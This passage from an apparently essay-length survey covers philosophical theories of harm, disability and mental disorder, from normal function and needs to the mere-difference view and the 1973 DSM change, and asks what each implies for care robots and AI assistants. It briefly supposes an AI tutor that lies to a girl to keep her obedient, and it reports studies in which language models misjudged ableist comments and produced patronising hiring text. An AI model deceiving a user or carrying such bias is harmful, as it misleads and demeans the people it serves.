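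Limbaugh counts a person as damaged if she is suffering something bad in itself, such as pain, or has a disposition that would produce such suffering in situations that members of her reference class typically face. He tests each disposition as it would work in people with no other dysfunction, because otherwise two faults could hide each other's effects. If one fault fills the sinuses with mucus and another dries them out, the patient may feel fine, although either fault alone would hurt.

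This handles the case of the man who has lost most of his insulin-producing cells better than the gross-output filter does, if the loss leaves him likely to become ill in ordinary circumstances. Feit objects that a disposition to be harmed is not itself a harm, just as a risk of harm is not. That seems right about the word "harm", and Limbaugh avoids much of the problem by calling the disposition "damage". A care robot should avoid giving its patient such a disposition, whatever we call it.

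A more worrying problem is that Limbaugh judges a condition by what it typically does to people of a certain kind. He discusses Feit's example of a mother who becomes infertile after an infection and is quite happy about it, because she and her partner had already decided to have no more children. Limbaugh still calls her infertility a disorder, since most women like her would be distressed. That may be a good way to classify infertility, but a robot guided by it would seemingly count a contraceptive pill as damaging a woman who wants it, because many others would be distressed to find that they couldn't conceive.

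Limbaugh also concedes that infertility might stop being a disorder if it no longer caused unhappiness and society no longer stigmatised it. Whether it counts as a disorder would then depend on people's attitudes. A machine could in principle survey those attitudes, so the question would still be factual, but surveys can't establish which states are bad in themselves. For that, Limbaugh relies on whatever theory of value turns out to be correct.

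### A definition based on needs

McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, look for a firmer foundation for a definition of harm in what living things need. They start from John Stuart Mill's principle that preventing harm to others can justify coercion. If hurt feelings were harms, this principle could support banning almost any unpopular opinion, so liberals need a definition of harm that excludes mere offence.

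McLeod and colleagues mean needs that an organism can't give up. A murderer stops needing a weapon if he changes his mind, but a hunger striker still needs food. They also require the need to be the organism's own, which they check with a linguistic test. If a king has ordered Tom's death, it may be true that Tom needs to be executed, but it sounds wrong to say that he *has a need* to be executed. Organisms have needs of their own for food and water, and for the abilities they use to get them.

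An agent then harms a patient, which can be any living thing, if and only if at least one of two clauses applies:

1. The agent's conduct causes or prolongs damage within the patient that removes, suspends or diminishes a power to meet needs, or prevents the patient from developing one.
2. The agent's conduct causes or prolongs conditions in the patient's surroundings that interfere with the development or full exercise of such powers. For beings that are or can become persons, it is also enough to interfere with "the full and informed exercise of the moral powers".

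The moral powers, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, are the capacities to judge what is just and to form a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life.

McLeod and colleagues illustrate the biological part with a jaguar. A broken tooth harms it under the first clause because the jaguar becomes worse at catching and eating prey, but purely cosmetic damage does not. If loggers clear the forest and prey becomes scarce, the jaguar itself has not changed, so it has not been damaged, though the loss of forest might harm it under the second clause. Captivity also falls under the second clause. A jaguar in a zoo may eat more regularly than a wild one, but it can't hunt, and McLeod and colleagues think keeping it there typically harms it.

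This account supplies a rule for several cases that the designers of healthcare robots had left to intuition. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe causes brief pain but doesn't reduce the person's ability to meet their needs, so it does no harm. A floor-cleaning robot that knocks away a shopper's cane harms her by interfering with her ability to get around. A chatbot that calls a novel dull may offend the novelist, but this alone doesn't harm her. Blocking an ambulance can harm the patient it was going to help, because the delay prolongs existing damage.

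According to Unruh, a person with a genetic condition that has been painful since birth is harmed, because she is badly off. McLeod and colleagues disagree. They accept that episodes of pain can be harms if they impair her ability to meet her needs, but they deny that the condition itself is one, because harm requires some change in her or her surroundings and she has always had the condition. On their view, a dysfunction can cause harm throughout a person's life without being a harm. If they are right, a list of medical conditions can't be treated as a list of harms. This is less of a problem for the proposal about AI, which concerns events that make people function less well and need not say anything about the conditions they were born with.

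McLeod and colleagues call their account non-comparative because the definition contains no terms of comparison, but this is hard to accept. Diminishing a power implies a comparison with how much of it there was before, and preventing someone from developing one implies a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. They admit in a note that when someone is prevented from acquiring a capacity, a comparison with other patients of the same kind is involved, so the account still needs a reference class in such cases. To know whether something has stunted a child's ability to feed herself, for example, we have to know what children her age can normally do.

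The account also excludes many wrongs. McLeod and colleagues hold that vandalism wrongs people without harming them, and they would presumably say the same about stealing a thousand dollars from a billionaire. They insist that disrespecting someone is not harming them. Yet they expect their account to count sexual assault as a harm because, they say, it damages the victim's capacities or affronts "the victim's status". If an affront to status is enough for harm, it is unclear why disrespect never counts as one.

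### Is need free of values?

McLeod and colleagues claim that the concept of need is generally not about what anyone ought to do or what is good. This is persuasive for basic biological needs, since a cactus needs water whether or not anybody cares about cacti. Other philosophers object that meeting a need matters only if it serves some end that matters, but McLeod and colleagues can answer that this concerns how important the need is, not whether the need exists. In their view, this importance comes from the moral significance of whoever has the need.

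The jaguar in the zoo is a harder case, because it has plenty of meat. McLeod and colleagues say its life is worse because it can exercise "the most axiologically significant" (most valuable) of its capacities only in the wild. This explanation already relies on ranking capacities by value, before the argument turns to human beings. They could avoid the ranking by taking whatever wild jaguars normally do as the standard. For people, that would mean finding a human equivalent of the wild jaguar, and it isn't obvious who that would be.

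The clause about moral powers depends more on values. McLeod and colleagues acknowledge that "greater roles for normative notions" are unavoidable as one moves from the needs of organisms to those of persons and citizens. They defend the clause by arguing that the moral powers are part of being a person in Rawls's sense. If so, such a person needs them by definition, and recognising this requires no value judgement.

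But someone still has to choose Rawls's sense. A devout father may agree about all of his daughter's biological needs and still deny that she needs the power to form her own conception of the good, because he thinks a good life consists in obeying God. No further facts about her body or brain will change his mind. Suppose an AI tutor lies to her about other ways of living to keep her obedient. Her organs are undamaged and she can still feed herself. On this account, the tutor still harms her because it interferes with her informed exercise of the moral powers, which is the part of the definition her father rejects.

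## Is disability a harm, or only a difference?

Harman's list of harms includes disability, between deformity and death, but many disabled people would remove it. Their case grew out of the disability rights movement of the 1970s and includes several distinct arguments. The philosopher of biology Ron Amundson rejects the biology claim, because he denies that science supports any division of human bodies into normal and abnormal. Defenders of the social model of disability grant that some bodies work less well than others, but they attribute the disadvantage to the way society treats the people who have them. This threatens the neutrality claim, because an engineer who measures only bodies treats social conditions, such as buildings with stairs, as given. Elizabeth Barnes argues for the mere-difference view, on which being disabled does not by itself make anyone worse off, and if she is right,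 the harm claim is false.

Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Boorse, for instance, rejects Amundson's argument outright but sees no conflict between the social model and his own theory.

### Is normality a biological mistake?

In *Against Normal Function* (2000), Amundson compares the belief in normal bodies to the belief in biological races. "Diversity of function is a fact of biology", he writes (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but he thinks biologists have no better grounds for sorting it into normal and abnormal than for sorting people into races. On his view, the sorting expresses a prejudice against unfashionable ways of doing things.

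One of Amundson's examples is a goat that a Dutch anatomist described in the 1940s. It was born without usable forelegs and learned to hop upright on its hind legs. Its bones and muscles grew into shapes that suited hopping, and it could get around even though no other goat was built like it. Amundson thinks such cases suggest that bodies do not develop towards a single design, and that an organism can often do the same job in more than one way.

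Boorse (2009), in *Disability and Medical Theory*, replies that Amundson must then deny that seeing is a normal function of human eyes, or that normal goats have four legs. This would contradict most recent philosophical work on biological function and discredit medicine as well as Boorse's theory. Pointing out that an organism's abilities depend on its surroundings does not help Amundson, because every species has typical activities in the places where it lives. Boorse sees no reason to treat human beings differently from crabs or rosebushes.

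Boorse is right about eyes, because human eyesight is not spread evenly between perfect vision and blindness, and it would be hard to explain what a lens or a retina does without mentioning sight. But Amundson's point that the same job can be done in different ways still holds for activities. The fastest wheelchair racers finish a marathon well ahead of the fastest runners. A racer's paralysed legs are below the norm on any plausible theory of function, but her ability to cover 26 miles is below the norm only if we measure running instead of travelling. A robot's designer can't determine from facts about her legs whether the robot should protect the ability to run or the ability to travel.

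Boorse also concedes that essentially everyone has an impairment, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify disabled people by looking for dysfunction. In disability research, "impairment" is the usual word for the medical side of a disability, and as far as he can tell it just means a noticeable pathological condition, so even a blister counts. Counting only dysfunctions of the whole person doesn't narrow the group enough. Boorse cites figures showing that 34 per cent of American adults are obese, 31 per cent have joint pain and at least a quarter are short-sighted, and he thinks most adults may well have some dysfunction of this kind.

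### What disables a person?

The social model of disability began with the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British group. *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability* quotes the claim in the group's founding principles that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". The group defined impairment as lacking a limb or having a defective limb, organ or bodily mechanism, and disability as the disadvantage that a society imposes when it takes little or no account of people with impairments. Amundson would hardly have used the word "defective", but the group could use it freely because its complaint was about buildings, employers and institutions.

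Boorse separates the stages with an example, using categories from the sociologist Saad Nagi. A wound severs an office worker's spinal cord halfway down his back. The wound is the active pathology, the blocked nerve signals are the impairment, and his inability to walk is a functional limitation. Only his inability to reach his desk, in a building that wheelchairs can't enter, is a disability in Nagi's sense. A ramp would remove the disability but leave the other three unchanged.

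On Boorse's analysis, to call someone disabled is to make a longer claim in disguise:

*An impairment $I$ restricts a person $x$ so much, when it comes to activities $A$ in surroundings $E$, that it justifies some consequence $C$ for $x$.*

The consequence might be a parking permit, a pension or a week off the team. Medicine can identify $I$, but people fix the other terms for their own purposes, so the same inflamed elbow disables a baseball pitcher and not a soccer player. Since Boorse's theory leaves open what to do about a disease, he can read the social model as an ethical demand to redesign the world until impairments no longer matter, and reject the demand without revising his biology. (He does reject it, remarking that its defenders have yet to say anything "either true or useful".)

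This defence of the biology claim weakens the neutrality claim. Suppose a care robot finds a wheelchair user stuck at the bottom of library steps. It could record the problem as legs that don't work or as a building without a ramp. Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice between them affects what people do next. A designer who gives the robot a model of a normal body but not of an accessible building has already made that choice.

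Some statements of the social model go too far in the other direction. Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, imagine a deaf person who fails to hear the roar of an approaching tiger. People could have built a world with visual tiger warnings, but if that made the harm social, every harm would be social, because people could have built the world in countless other ways. They also point out that an arrangement can disadvantage deaf people without being unjust. Spoken conversation is probably one such arrangement.

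Philosophers of harm have mostly made the opposite mistake. They use blindness as a stock example of harm and rarely consider where the blind person lives, as Clair Baleshta observes in *Oppression, Harm, and Feminist Philosophy* on the Blog of the APA. Hanser lists sight as a basic good, and Harman, whose account of harm is non-comparative, uses blindness as an example of a bad state. Judith Jarvis Thomson writes that a blind human being "fares simply badly". Baleshta asks us to imagine two people who go blind. One has good assistive technology and public services, and lives in a society that doesn't stigmatize blindness. The other has none of these advantages. Baleshta thinks going blind seriously harms the second person but may not harm the first at all.

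The last part is doubtful, since even the first person has to learn to read and cross roads again. But the example does show that nobody can tell how large the harm is by examining the eyes. Baleshta also objects that Feinberg and Thomson give less weight to harms that befall only unusually vulnerable people. Feinberg compares such a person to a window so brittle that a sneeze breaks it. The objection applies directly to software. A developer who tested a flashing animation on typical users would find nothing wrong with it, but it could still give a user with photosensitive epilepsy a seizure.

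### The mere-difference view

In *Disability, Health, and Normal Function*, Barnes writes that no idea has influenced philosophical discussions of health more than normal function. She can accept Boorse's norm, because her mere-difference view concerns what follows from being outside it. She compares physical disability to being gay or belonging to a minority. In her view, it makes a person unusual and can make life much harder in a prejudiced society, but it is not a defect in the person's life. She limits the view to physical disabilities and accepts that a disability can be good, bad or indifferent for someone, "depending on what it is combined with". The Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025) contrasts her with Peter Singer, who has held that disabled people's lives are typically worse.

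Her opponents have been slower to say exactly what they believe. Crawley (2022), in *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, argues that they should make a claim about probability. If $W_d$ is how well a person's life would go with a disability and $W_n$ how well it would go without, the claim is

$$P(W_d < W_n) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

usually with the proviso that we set aside the effects of ableism, meaning prejudice and discrimination against disabled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) points out that many critics of the traditional view could accept a claim this weak. It would be true if disability had a 51 per cent chance of making life very slightly worse. It is also hard to test, since nobody has lived in a world without ableism, and such a world could take many forms that would suit different people.

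Jeff McMahan has an argument that doesn't depend on such a world. He reasons that if each disability were neutral, all of them together would be neutral too, and nobody can believe that about a person who had every disability. He concludes that single disabilities must have bad effects that add up. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman have a good answer. They say most people have far more ways of getting the good things in life than they need, so someone who can't hear symphonies can still enjoy sunsets. A whole kind of good becomes unreachable only when a person loses many of these ways together. That would explain why having every disability is terrible even if having one is not, though it also means that each disability leaves a person with fewer ways to spare.

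### Would it be all right to make people disabled?

The best-known objection to Barnes is that her view seems to permit causing disability, since it is unclear why deafening someone would be wrong if being deaf is no worse than being able to hear.

Barnes answers that causing a disability can be wrong for other reasons. In one of her cases, a man fooling around with a laser at work blinds a colleague. He has interfered in her life without her consent or justification, and he has taken the risk that she will hate being blind. She also faces what Barnes calls transition costs, because she has to learn new ways of doing almost everything and may have to give up plans she cared about. These reasons hold even if people who are used to being blind live as well as anyone else.

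The answer works for adults, but if the harm lies in the transition, then sudden changes towards the norm can also be harmful, which is inconsistent with the harm claim. The psychologist Richard Gregory studied a man who had been blind since infancy and gained his sight at 52, after corneal grafts. He became depressed and died within two years.

Barnes's view is harder to defend in cases involving babies. Suppose that, in a society that fully accommodates deaf people, one drug makes a hearing newborn deaf and another makes a deaf newborn hear. Neither child has habits to unlearn, and both drugs interfere with a child who can't consent. A defender of the mere-difference view seems bound to treat the two drugs alike, but most people would not. Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?*, are among those who think Barnes's answer to this objection fails.

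Barnes suspects that people who react differently to the two drugs already believe that disability is bad, so their reaction isn't independent evidence for that belief. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu respond that philosophers test theories against reactions like these all the time. Barnes says in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* that they misunderstood her view and overlooked what is special about our evidence in this area. Her suspicion seems reasonable, since most people who have the reaction have never been deaf, but the reaction still counts as weak evidence.

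Savulescu and Kahane discuss Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf couple who wanted a deaf child and chose a sperm donor with five generations of deafness in his family. *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?* considers such choices in light of Barnes's view. The couple did not deafen anyone, because with another donor they would have had a different child. As with the descendants harmed by nuclear waste, a comparison with how the child would otherwise have fared does not show that the child is worse off.

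The designer of a care robot doesn't need this debate to be settled. Barnes and her critics agree that the robot must not blind its patient, and her reasons are enough to justify that rule. But they would disagree about a system that advised fertility clinics.

### Well-being instead of normality

Savulescu and Kahane drop the norm altogether. On their welfarist account, a disability is any stable physical or psychological property of a person that significantly reduces her well-being in her circumstances, not counting the effects of prejudice against it. "Normal" doesn't appear in the definition, and the results can be surprising. Asthma and short-sightedness are mild disabilities. Poor impulse control could be a worse one than a missing arm. A few people feel so strongly that one of their limbs does not belong to them that they want a surgeon to amputate it. If nothing else relieves their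 distress, Savulescu and Kahane say, the healthy limb might be the disability. (Reynolds, in *Toward a Critical Theory of Harm*, argues that the usual objection to such operations, that surgeons must do no harm, relies on suspect ideas of biological and statistical normality.)

This definition strains the meaning of "disability", because it makes "harmless disability" a contradiction in terms. It is more useful as advice to the designer of an AI system, since it directs attention to the person's life. But normal function was attractive because it seemed to avoid the need to agree on an account of well-being, and Savulescu and Kahane say openly that we must first agree on one. They think people agree about enough cases to make a start, and chronic pain is surely one. The designer would also have to separate the effects of prejudice from those of everything else in a person's surroundings,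 which nobody knows how to do precisely.

Campbell and Stramondo (2017), in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being*, reject the view that disability is typically bad, but they don't claim that it is typically neutral. They think most disabilities are neutral in themselves, but that a disability affects so much of a person's life, for better and for worse, that its overall effect varies too much to generalise about. Gould (2020), in *The Complicated but Plain Relationship of Intellectual Disability and Well-being*, questions whether this holds for intellectual disability.

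Variation of this kind can make averages misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two hypothetical life-saving operations. One always leaves the patient with moderately stiff limbs. The other does no damage 98 times in 100, but twice in 100 it leaves the patient totally paralysed and in severe chronic pain. If the average losses were about the same, a robot that compared them would tell any patient that the choice made no difference, even though a cautious patient and a bold one could sensibly choose differently.

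### What disabled people report

In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said that their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because outsiders tend to assume that such lives are miserable. The interviews were open-ended and the sample was not representative, so the percentage is a poor guide to disabled people in general. People who quote the study as proof that disability makes no difference also tend to overlook that nearly half of the group did not rate their quality of life as good or excellent.

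Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 practising American physicians for a paper published in 2021, and 82.4 per cent said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. That figure does not show how much worse they think it is. An older American survey gives a better idea of how far outsiders, including medical staff, misjudge life with a disability. Only 18 per cent of emergency care staff imagined that they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 per cent of a group of people with such an injury said they were.

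Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, are better at detecting change. The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and it recovered very little. If satisfaction followed a bell curve, a person who started in the middle of the population would drop to about the 34th percentile with the smallest fall and the 10th with the largest. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), who also used the British panel, estimated a greater recovery, with people eventually regaining about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one.

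These results count against the idea that people's well-being fully recovers. A review by Avram Hiller, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of studies. Disabled people on average rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and people with certain disabilities rate theirs much lower. Hiller doubts that ableism explains the whole gap, but he also finds strong evidence that most disabled people have good lives. So doctors may be right that there is a gap but badly overestimate its size.

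None of this shows what disability does "by itself". We can split the drop in a person's satisfaction $t$ years after onset into parts:

$$\Delta_t = T_t + S + B$$

Here $T_t$ is the remaining loss from the transition, $S$ is the loss caused by society's treatment of the person, and $B$ is the loss the impairment would cause in a fair society. Barnes's view implies that $B$ is about zero on average, and her opponents think it is positive. Lucas's data suggest that $\Delta_t$ stays large after $T_t$ should have faded, but a survey can't show how much of the remaining loss is $S$ and how much is $B$. The two may not even be separable. Steps don't harm the office worker unless he is paralysed, and paralysis harms him less where there are no steps, so part of his loss depends on both the steps and the paralysis. The panels also follow people who became disabled as adults, often along with an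 illness or the loss of a job. They don't show how life goes for someone born deaf.

### Can contented people be wrong?

Some philosophers and health economists distrust the favourable reports. People who become disabled adapt, and they do so in different ways. A man who loses his sight may learn to read braille, which gives him back something he had lost. He may also lower his ambitions, or start comparing himself with other blind people instead of with his old friends. Sceptics liken this to Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. If they are right, a high score may only mean that someone has stopped hoping for more. (Health economists have a practical interest in the answer, because disability weights depend on whose ratings they use.)

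Barnes replies that the comparison with the fox assumes what the sceptics need to prove. We know the fox has missed something good because we know grapes are sweet. The dispute is about whether a blind person has missed something comparable, so the sceptics need independent evidence that blindness is bad before they can dismiss the testimony.

She is right that contentment alone should not arouse suspicion. Nearly everyone adjusts their goals to what is possible, and we don't doubt the happiness of a man who gave up on becoming an astronaut. But more surveys won't end the argument, because it is partly about what well-being is. If well-being consists in pleasant experience, a man who has got used to his condition is better off. If it consists in achievement, knowledge and other goods that count whatever he feels about them, getting used to his condition may have improved his mood and little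 else. Developers who trained an AI system to learn about well-being from users' ratings would be building in the first view, even if they had never discussed it.

### Minds that work differently

The neurodiversity movement, which autistic people began in the 1990s, makes a similar case about minds. Its members regard autism, dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as part of the natural variety of human minds, and often compare this variety to biodiversity.

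Boorse and Wakefield both ask whether a mechanism inside one person does its job. Ecologists often ask instead what an organism contributes to the system around it. Earthworms, for example, aerate the soil. In *Neurodiversity and the Social Ecology of Mental Functions* (2021), the philosopher Robert Chapman proposes to treat mental functions the same way, by asking how different minds contribute to the groups they belong to. In an invented example, most members of a software team get along easily and overlook small inconsistencies, but one autistic engineer can't leave an inconsistency alone. The engineer may seem deficient in flexibility compared with the average person, but the same trait helps the team by leading the engineer to catch errors.

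Boorse's answer to theories of this kind is that whole organisms do have functions in an ecological sense, but that this sense is irrelevant to health. Earthworms can be good for the soil while they are ill. Such an account is also uncomfortable because a trait can help a group while making the person who has it miserable. And if people's minds function well only insofar as they contribute something, those who need a great deal of care and give little back in any obvious way would count as functioning badly, which can't be what the movement wants.

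Still, Chapman's approach exposes mistakes that comparing people with the average would encourage. Many autistic people make and keep friends in unusual ways, and these friendships can be as deep as any others. An assistant that coached an autistic user to make more small talk might make his social behaviour more typical but leave him with fewer friends.

### How language models judge disability

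*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2025), by Mahika Phutane and colleagues, compares the judgements of language models with those of disabled people. They collected 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people and had language models and toxicity classifiers (programs that moderators use to detect abuse) rate how toxic and how ableist each comment was. They also recruited 190 participants to rate the comments and assess the models' explanations. The models and classifiers gave the comments lower toxicity ratings than disabled people did, and their ratings of ableism were erratic. The explanations often rested on wrong assumptions, and participants found them judgemental.

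A follow-up study suggests that the solution is not simply to make models more sensitive. Phutane and Aditya Vashistha translated the comments into Hindi, tested four American and four Indian models, and compared the models' judgments with those of 175 disabled people from the two countries. This time the Western models overestimated the harm and the Indian ones underestimated it. All eight rated the same comment as less harmful in Hindi than in English. Disabled people in India also paid more attention than those in the United States to the speaker's intent and relationship to the listener, so there was no single "disabled perspective" for a model to match.

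Another 2025 study by Phutane and colleagues used 2,820 hiring scenarios to test how six models describe disabled people. Conversations about disabled candidates contained many more harmful patterns than those about other candidates, such as treating a candidate as an inspiration or as a token. These patterns are easy to miss because they sound like praise. A manager who calls an applicant inspiring for turning up to work in a wheelchair is still judging him by how far he is from the norm.

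The studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates matter less than the kinds of error. They also measured the models' responses to comments and job candidates, not their estimates of how well disabled people live. But a model that learned about disability from what most people write would probably absorb outsiders' assumptions, including those of the doctors in Iezzoni's survey. Defining harm as dysfunction would make those assumptions look scientific.

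### A Deaf user asks about a cochlear implant

Suppose a 34-year-old teacher asks an AI assistant whether she should get a cochlear implant. She was born deaf and belongs to a signing community, whose members many people call Deaf, with a capital D. Her parents, husband, pupils and most of her friends sign. She can hear some low-pitched sound in one ear.

A surgeon fits a cochlear implant by threading electrodes into the cochlea, the spiral part of the inner ear, where they stimulate the hearing nerve directly. An external device picks up sound and sends the signal to the electrodes. Adults who once heard speech often learn to understand it again. Adults deaf from birth usually gain much less, and many become aware of sounds without being able to follow a conversation. The operation can also destroy any natural hearing left in the ear.

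An assistant that took the harm claim literally would have to warn the teacher against the operation. Her cochleas work far below the norm, but nothing is making them worse, so she suffers no harm if she does nothing. The operation is the only event in prospect that might make part of her body work less well. The assistant would have to give the same warning even to someone who was desperate to hear again. Its designers could avoid this by counting the implant as part of a person's hearing, but the assistant would then favour surgery for anyone whose hearing it would bring closer to the norm. In both versions, the assistant would disregard the fact that the teacher spends her days among people who sign.

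It helps to compare her with a 52-year-old man who lost his hearing to meningitis two months ago and whose wife and colleagues don't sign.

| View | The teacher | The man who had meningitis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal function | Both cochleas are far below the norm | Both cochleas are far below the norm |
| Social model | Look first at interpreters, captions and visual alarms | The same, though his family would also have to learn to sign |
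| Mere difference | Being deaf does not make her worse off; becoming hearing has transition costs | Being deaf need not make him worse off in the end, but the transition costs are heavy now |
| Welfarist account | Deafness may be a trivial disability for her, or none | Deafness is probably a serious disability for him |

Only the first view describes both people the same way. That description is true and medically useful, but it is not a reason for either of them to have surgery. Savulescu and Kahane think deafness is a disability for most people, but they accept that staying deaf may be better for adults whose lives are closely tied to being deaf, and that for them hearing could count as a kind of disability.

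A good assistant would therefore tell the teacher what the implant is likely to do for someone with her history, including the risk to her remaining hearing, and ask what she hopes to gain. Perhaps she wants to hear her baby cry at night, and a flashing monitor might work as well. Or she may be curious about sound and willing to accept modest results. The assistant shouldn't assume that she would be betraying her community, since plenty of Deaf people have implants and go on signing. It should tell the man that his decision is urgent, because bone can grow inside the cochlea after meningitis and make the operation harder.

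If the question came from the hearing parents of a deaf baby, all the disagreements about newborns would apply. The child has no settled way of life to protect and can't say what it wants, and implants work better when implanted early. But all sides can agree that growing up without fluent access to any language would harm the child. The assistant could tell the parents that their baby can start learning to sign now, whatever they decide about surgery.

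## Does the standard work for psychological harm?

A doctor can test a baby's cochlea by playing clicks into the ear and measuring the response. Psychiatrists have no comparable test for most mental disorders. Brinkmann (2024), in *What are Mental Disorders?*, reports that nobody has yet found a valid biomarker in psychiatry, meaning a physical sign, such as a protein in the blood, that identifies a disorder. Two people with the same diagnosis may not share any fault in the brain. Psychiatrists therefore diagnose people by what they say, feel and do, and have to infer any underlying dysfunction.

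To make that inference, they need to know what the parts of the mind are for. Wakefield thinks natural selection designed mental mechanisms just as it designed hearts. A soldier who is terrified before an attack has a working fear mechanism, while someone who feels the same terror in a safe kitchen may have a faulty one. Boorse agrees with Wakefield that a list of mental dysfunctions requires a theory of mental functions, a mental counterpart to physiology. Physiologists can describe in detail what a kidney does, but psychologists still disagree about whether the mind contains separate mechanisms of this kind.

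Brinkmann doubts that the standard works for psychological harm. He argues that nobody can separate what evolved in the mind from what a culture added, because genes produce abilities only in a person who is growing up in a particular environment. Hearts also develop in an environment, so this can't be the whole objection. But a healthy heart works in much the same way in Denmark as in Bali, whereas people in the two places may have quite different ideas about when to weep.

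Wakefield can't inspect the mechanism, so he looks at whether a reaction fits its cause. Sadness far out of proportion to a loss suggests to him that the mechanism has broken. Nishi, in *Harmful Dysfunction and Mental Illness*, objects that "disproportionate" has to mean "unreasonable", which is a judgement about how people ought to respond. It can't mean "unusual", because Wakefield defines function by evolution, not statistics. Nishi borrows an example of a couple who freeze under poor cover during a bombing raid, a few metres from a shelter. Their reaction is irrational and could kill them, but they are not mentally ill.

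Wakefield could reply that he treats disproportion only as evidence of dysfunction, just as a smoke alarm going off without smoke is evidence of a fault but not the fault itself. This is a good defence of his definition, but it is less help to a chatbot, which has only the evidence and would have to decide from a few pages of text whether a user's sadness is out of proportion.

### When disobedience was a symptom

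Before the American Civil War, the physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he called drapetomania. He had a second diagnosis for those who disregarded their masters' property rights. Soviet psychiatrists later diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia." These doctors treated rules about how people should behave as facts about how minds work.

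Naturalists can say that these doctors misapplied the idea of dysfunction, because no mental mechanism has failed in someone who runs away from slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people also routinely distinguish the sick from the merely deviant. When somebody commits a crime, we usually question his morals and not his sanity. If "ill" only meant "badly behaved", it would be hard to explain why we have both ideas.

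The standard of normal function, correctly applied, implies that drapetomania is not a disorder, but Cartwright believed he was applying it correctly. When a doctor claims that a heart is failing, a colleague can check by listening to it. A colleague who doubted Cartwright could only have pointed to the same behaviour, enslaved people running away, and disagreed about what it meant. An AI system that learned what healthy minds are like from clinical records would have the same problem. A system trained on the files of a Soviet psychiatric hospital would have learned that writing pamphlets against the government is a symptom of mental illness.

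### What happened in 1973?

The removal of homosexuality from the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) is a harder case, because philosophers still disagree about the participants' reasons even though the participants left a record of them. The DSM's first edition, in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and its second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation".

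*Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) describes research that psychiatrists had mostly ignored until then. Alfred Kinsey's surveys of thousands of people who were not patients found that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists claimed. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave psychological tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. But Drescher considers activism the most important catalyst. Protesters disrupted the association's meetings in 1970 and 1971, and at the 1972 meeting a gay psychiatrist spoke in disguise, as Dr H. Anonymous, because he feared for his career.

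The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer explained the change in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). He argued that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress or is regularly associated with "some generalized impairment in social effectiveness or functioning". Many gay people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify. The only remaining ground for calling it a disorder was that it fell short of what society considered optimal. Spitzer replied that psychiatrists who accepted that ground would also have to list celibacy, religious fanaticism, racism, male chauvinism and vegetarianism as disorders.

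He did not say that homosexuality was normal. He expected activists to claim that psychiatry had recognised it as normal, and wrote that they would be wrong. The association's trustees adopted his proposal in December 1973, and 58 per cent of about 10,000 voting members later upheld the decision.

Naturalists can read the decision to declassify homosexuality as science correcting itself. On their account, prejudice had kept psychiatrists from looking at the evidence, and when they looked, they found no malfunction. Hooker's study supports part of this account, because it refuted the claim that all gay men were severely disturbed. But it did not test whether same-sex attraction is itself a dysfunction, and naturalists disagree about that. Boorse's theory, the leading naturalist one, still classifies homosexuality as a disease because of its effect on reproduction, so it is hard to see the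 decision as a success for naturalism.

Normativists see a change in values, and the timing supports them. Protests started the debate, as *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* notes, and Kinsey's and Hooker's results were already more than ten years old. But protest can also make people look at evidence they have ignored, so the timing doesn't settle the matter.

Wakefield thinks the decision was about harm. Spitzer never made up his mind about whether homosexuality involved a dysfunction. As Wakefield reconstructs Spitzer's argument, people in an overpopulated world with widespread birth control increasingly valued sexual relationships more for mutual satisfaction than for children. Gay people could have mutually satisfying relationships, so apart from oppression they suffered no harm. Spitzer later said that the issue was "a value judgment about heterosexuality".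 Wakefield's reading fits Spitzer's 1973 document best, since the document is almost entirely about distress and social life and explicitly leaves the origin of homosexuality open.

Boorse thinks this shows only how far psychiatry had strayed from the rest of medicine, where a condition can be a disease without harming anybody. He also points out that Spitzer counted social disapproval or trouble with the law as harm when it resulted from other sexual deviations, but ignored it when gay people faced it.

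The word "functioning" may be the important detail for an AI developer. Spitzer used it to mean how well people manage their work and relationships, as psychiatrists still do. Boorse and Wakefield use "function" to mean the job of a part of the body or mind. A gay man can function badly in Spitzer's sense because his employer sacks gay people, even though every part of his mind works. A developer who reads in a clinical manual that a disorder involves "impaired functioning" could easily mistake this for a biological finding.

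Spitzer's test was also flawed, because it introduced a new diagnosis for gay people who were unhappy about being gay, even where prejudice had made them unhappy. Critics asked whether short people who disliked their height were mentally ill too. The association dropped the last version of the diagnosis in 1987.

### Is grief a disorder?

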